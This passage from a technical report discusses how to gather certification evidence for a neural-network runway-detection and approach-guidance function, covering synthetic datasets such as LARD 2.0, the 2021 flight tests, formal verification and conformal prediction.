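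They also deliberately trained on every airport where the aircraft would operate, which they call "healthy" overfitting. This suits a cargo airline with 65 known airports if the operating conditions list those airports. If a manufacturer sells the function for any suitable runway, the test airports must be absent from the training data.

### Coverage and synthetic images

The test data must cover every part of the operational design domain. Balduzzi and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and counting how many contained at least one training or validation image. About 70% did. The empty boxes were mostly positions that would be dangerous to fly, such as steep approaches far to one side. The researchers also found too few images of bad weather, desert airports and runways wider than 50 m.

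The measure is useful for finding gaps, but one image is enough to fill a box, while testing a 95% requirement takes hundreds of independent outputs. Splitting the 1,000 position boxes by four seasons and three kinds of weather also raises their number to 12,000. The approach function therefore has only 20 test groups, and the developer has to spread the approaches in each group over many airports.

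Synthetic images can cover conditions that are dangerous or expensive to fly in. The largest open example for runways is *LARD 2.0*, which was built in five steps.

1. They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with adequate satellite imagery, which have about 980 runways.
2. For each runway, they drew 30 random aircraft positions and orientations, ten in each of three distance bands.
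3. Five image sources rendered the same views: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.
4. They measured the runway corners separately in each source. They placed a virtual camera directly above each threshold, used a detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images to find the corners, and converted the pixels to coordinates.
5. They discarded defective images, such as views from inside a hill or of runways with an undulating surface. About 110,000 of a possible 150,000 remained.

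The researchers had to measure the corners separately in each source because the same coordinates fall in slightly different places in each, and a few metres of error would spoil the labels. They assigned half of the airports to training and half to testing, so no test runway appears in training.

The benchmark measures how well a network draws a box around each runway. A detector trained on runways inside the operational design domain reached an average precision of 0.967 when the overlap between its box and the true one had to be at least 50% of their combined area. This fell to 0.812 when the required overlap was 75%. The 50% criterion is very loose for landing, because a box of the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is 15 m for an aligned runway 45 m wide. The benchmark therefore provides evidence of how well a network finds runways, but it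 does not measure the corner or position errors that the approach function's requirements limit.

Detection near the edge of the domain depended on the training data. The detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 57% of the runways just outside it, while one trained on both kinds found 95%. The ordinary score counted these extra detections as mistakes, which lowered the second detector's precision inside the domain to 0.870. The researchers therefore defined an extended score, which counts whichever near-boundary runways give the detector its best result. This score is fair for comparing detectors, but a certification test needs a fixed rule for the boundary because testers cannot choose the correct answers after seeing the outputs.

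In the comparison between image sources, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on all four other sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. If a network cannot transfer from one simulator to another, passing a test in a single simulator is weak evidence that it will work on real runways. In Daedalean's project, the median error for the threshold output was 0.8 pixels on held-out synthetic images and 1.6 on real ones, so a test on synthetic images alone would have understated the error on real images by half.

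*LARD 2.0* also can't replace flight tests because its images show good weather and are separate views instead of complete approaches. Without complete approaches, a developer can't measure how long an error lasts. A developer should report synthetic and real results separately, as Daedalean did, and fly enough of the simulated approaches to measure the difference between the two.

### The 2021 flights and later ones

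The FAA and Daedalean conducted two flights with 18 approaches in Florida on 31 March 2021. The prototype used a 12.3-megapixel camera at six images a second. Some of the runways had appeared in the training data, but those at Vero Beach had not.

The project's published sample of requirements specifies the ranges of brightness, sharpness, contrast and distance in which the network "shall identify runways", but no position accuracy, so there is no design error to compare with the measured one. The comparison with ordinary GPS also cannot show whether the system would meet a 3 m requirement.

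The failures are more informative. On the first approach the system began guiding at 1.9 nautical miles. On the evening flight this distance shrank as the light faded, but stayed above 1 nautical mile until the final landing. Between airports, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. On two evening approaches it locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The filter for unfamiliar images was not yet running, and Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version easily recognised the situation. Even if all 18 approaches had succeeded, this would have shown only that the failure probability was below 15%.

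Later flights have gone further in operation. According to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), Moog and Daedalean flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter in 2025 that navigated autonomously without GPS by recognising features on the ground, and they also tested landing guidance. Such a flight shows that the vision system and the flight controls work together. The best recent evidence for the accuracy and integrity requirements is the set of more than a million real images that Klushyn and colleagues used in 2026, because it has differential GPS as a reference.

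### What a proof about the network covers

Tests sample a few of the possible images. Formal verification instead proves something about every image in a defined set. For a network *f* that locates runway corners, the usual statement is

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

where x is a given image, x′ any altered version of it, ε the largest change in a pixel's brightness and δ the largest movement of a corner.

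A verifier can prove this limit by computing the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron subtracts half of a second pixel from half of a first, where the first lies between 98 and 102 and the second between 58 and 62. Its output must lie between 18 and 22. The verifier repeats this calculation through the network until it has ranges for the corner positions. The ranges become too wide because simple range arithmetic ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value between 18 and 22, their difference is zero, but the arithmetic gives −4 to 4. The verifier therefore splits the input range into smaller parts and checks each one, a method called branch and bound. It either proves the limit or finds an altered image that violates it.

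Kouvaros and colleagues have applied formal verification to networks that find keypoints for aircraft pose estimation, as *LARD 2.0* notes. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) extends verification from the keypoints to the pose, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) concerns joint limits on several keypoints. Joint limits matter when distance is computed from a runway's width in the image. At 2 km, a runway 45 m wide spans 45 pixels. If each near corner may move 1 pixel independently, the width can shrink to 43 pixels, which changes the computed distance by 93 m. If the proof also limits the change in width to 0.2 pixels, the distance changes by at most about 9 m.

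A proof that limits how much the network's position estimate changes when the image is altered still falls far short of proving the estimate accurate. One reason is that it compares the network's estimates with each other, not with the aircraft's true position. If the network places the aircraft 12 m too far right in the original image, and the proof limits the change to 0.5 m, every altered image gives an error between 11.5 and 12.5 m, so the function passes the proof but is misleading on all of them.

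The proof also covers only a very small part of the image variation that occurs in flight. A typical proof might allow each pixel to change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. If the aircraft moves 1 m sideways at 2 km from the runway, the runway edge moves by one pixel in the image, and a pixel that showed grass may now show white paint, a change of perhaps 100 levels. The proof doesn't cover that change, or the changes caused by a shadow or a wet surface. Durand and colleagues make a similar criticism of proofs about pixel noise, and add that formal verifiers are slow and limited to small networks of a simple type.

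Finally, each proof covers only one image and others close to it. A developer who proves robustness around 10,000 images must still show that those images represent the operating conditions, just as they would for a set of test images.

A proof about position has to include a model of how the runway and camera produce the image. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses geometric models of the scene for this purpose. Such a proof can set a limit in metres on the position error over a range of aircraft positions, but only for the modelled runway. It does not cover worn paint, haze or repairs that the model leaves out.

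Formal methods work much better on the conventional code than on the network. The rule that the function flags an output as "not usable" when its protection level exceeds 10 m has only a few inputs, and a tool can prove it for all their values. The same is true of the rule for three disagreeing channels. Timing analysis can establish the longest delay. For the network, proof works best as a supplement to testing, to show that sensor noise or rounding on the aircraft's processor cannot move a predicted corner far.

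### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound for the next one without assuming that they are Gaussian. For the approach function, it would work like this:

1. Fly 999 calibration approaches and record the largest lateral error on each.
2. Sort these 999 errors by size.
3. Take the 950th as the bound.

The largest error on the next approach then has at least a 95% probability of being at or below the bound. The method requires that the approaches be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If they are, the new approach's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 950 of those places are at or below the bound. The calculation uses one error per approach because 2,400 images from the same landing are not exchangeable with images from a new one.

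The guarantee is attractive because it holds for any network, although a poor one gets a large bound. *LARD 2.0* describes work by Zouzou and colleagues that applies conformal methods to runway detectors.

The method loses its advantage at very small probabilities. For the integrity limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, it needs at least 300,000 calibration approaches, and the bound is the largest error among them. This bound is guaranteed to meet the limit only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the bound from one particular set meets the limit has to fly 900,000 approaches, the same number as in the failure-free test.

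The guarantee is also an average over conditions, so it can hide failures in a rare condition such as haze. Calibrating separately for each test group fixes this for the conditions the developer has named.

The main weakness of a conformal bound is that it assumes flights resemble the calibration data. A bound calibrated on approaches flown in Florida in March gives no guarantee for Norway in November. The cell-counting experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues showed how far coverage can fall on unfamiliar images. A conformal bound is therefore suitable evidence for the 95% requirements within a well-sampled test group, but it can't replace the monitors that detect when conditions have changed.

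### Evidence for each requirement

The table assumes that the developer has frozen the software and kept the test airports out of the training data. Counts from the 3/p rule are valid only if there are no failures.

| Requirement | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 235 to 3,700 approaches with a corrected satellite reference | Airports unlike those in the test |
| Covariance matrix (each axis and all together) | The same approaches | Large, rare errors; conditions without a test group |
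| Persistence of errors | Correlation times from complete approaches | Errors that last the whole approach |
| Delay, validity flag and permitted use of the matrix | Timing analysis, code review and proof | Little that is specific to vision |
| Integrity of the protection level | 900,000 approaches per sky condition, or separate tests of causes and checks | A direct test is rarely affordable; the alternatives assume independence and realistic faults |
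| List of causes | Simulated and staged cases, such as 182 approaches with glare | How often each cause occurs; causes nobody has listed |
| Availability | 300 approaches | A different mix of weather in service |
| Residual test | 750 inserted faults per distance band | Corners that are wrong but consistent |
| Image filter | 300 independent images from each named set | Kinds of degradation without a set |
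| Comparison with satellite position | Inserted offsets and code tests | No check when the signal is lost |
| Three-channel rule | Proof of the logic | Three channels with the same error |
| Common errors | 100 serious errors for each named cause, mostly simulated | Such errors are too rare in flight to confirm the simulation |
| Small movement | 300 independent pairs of simulated images | Constant errors; realism of the images |
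| Human reference | Pilots and the function mark the same images | Does not measure position error |
| Landing threshold and reported snow | Database checks and code tests | Late or incorrect airport reports |
| Unreported snow and threshold evidence | 300 independent images with hidden markings | Few real examples |
| Height above or below the approach path | The same methods as for lateral integrity | The hazard analysis has yet to set the limits |
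| Network, implementation and labels | Corner errors in pixels, comparison of processors, and surveys | Does not establish accuracy in metres |
| Training images and augmentation | Counts against the written lists | Meeting the counts does not make the network accurate |
| Handover to other equipment | The supplier's tests with recorded faults | Faults that the recordings do not contain |
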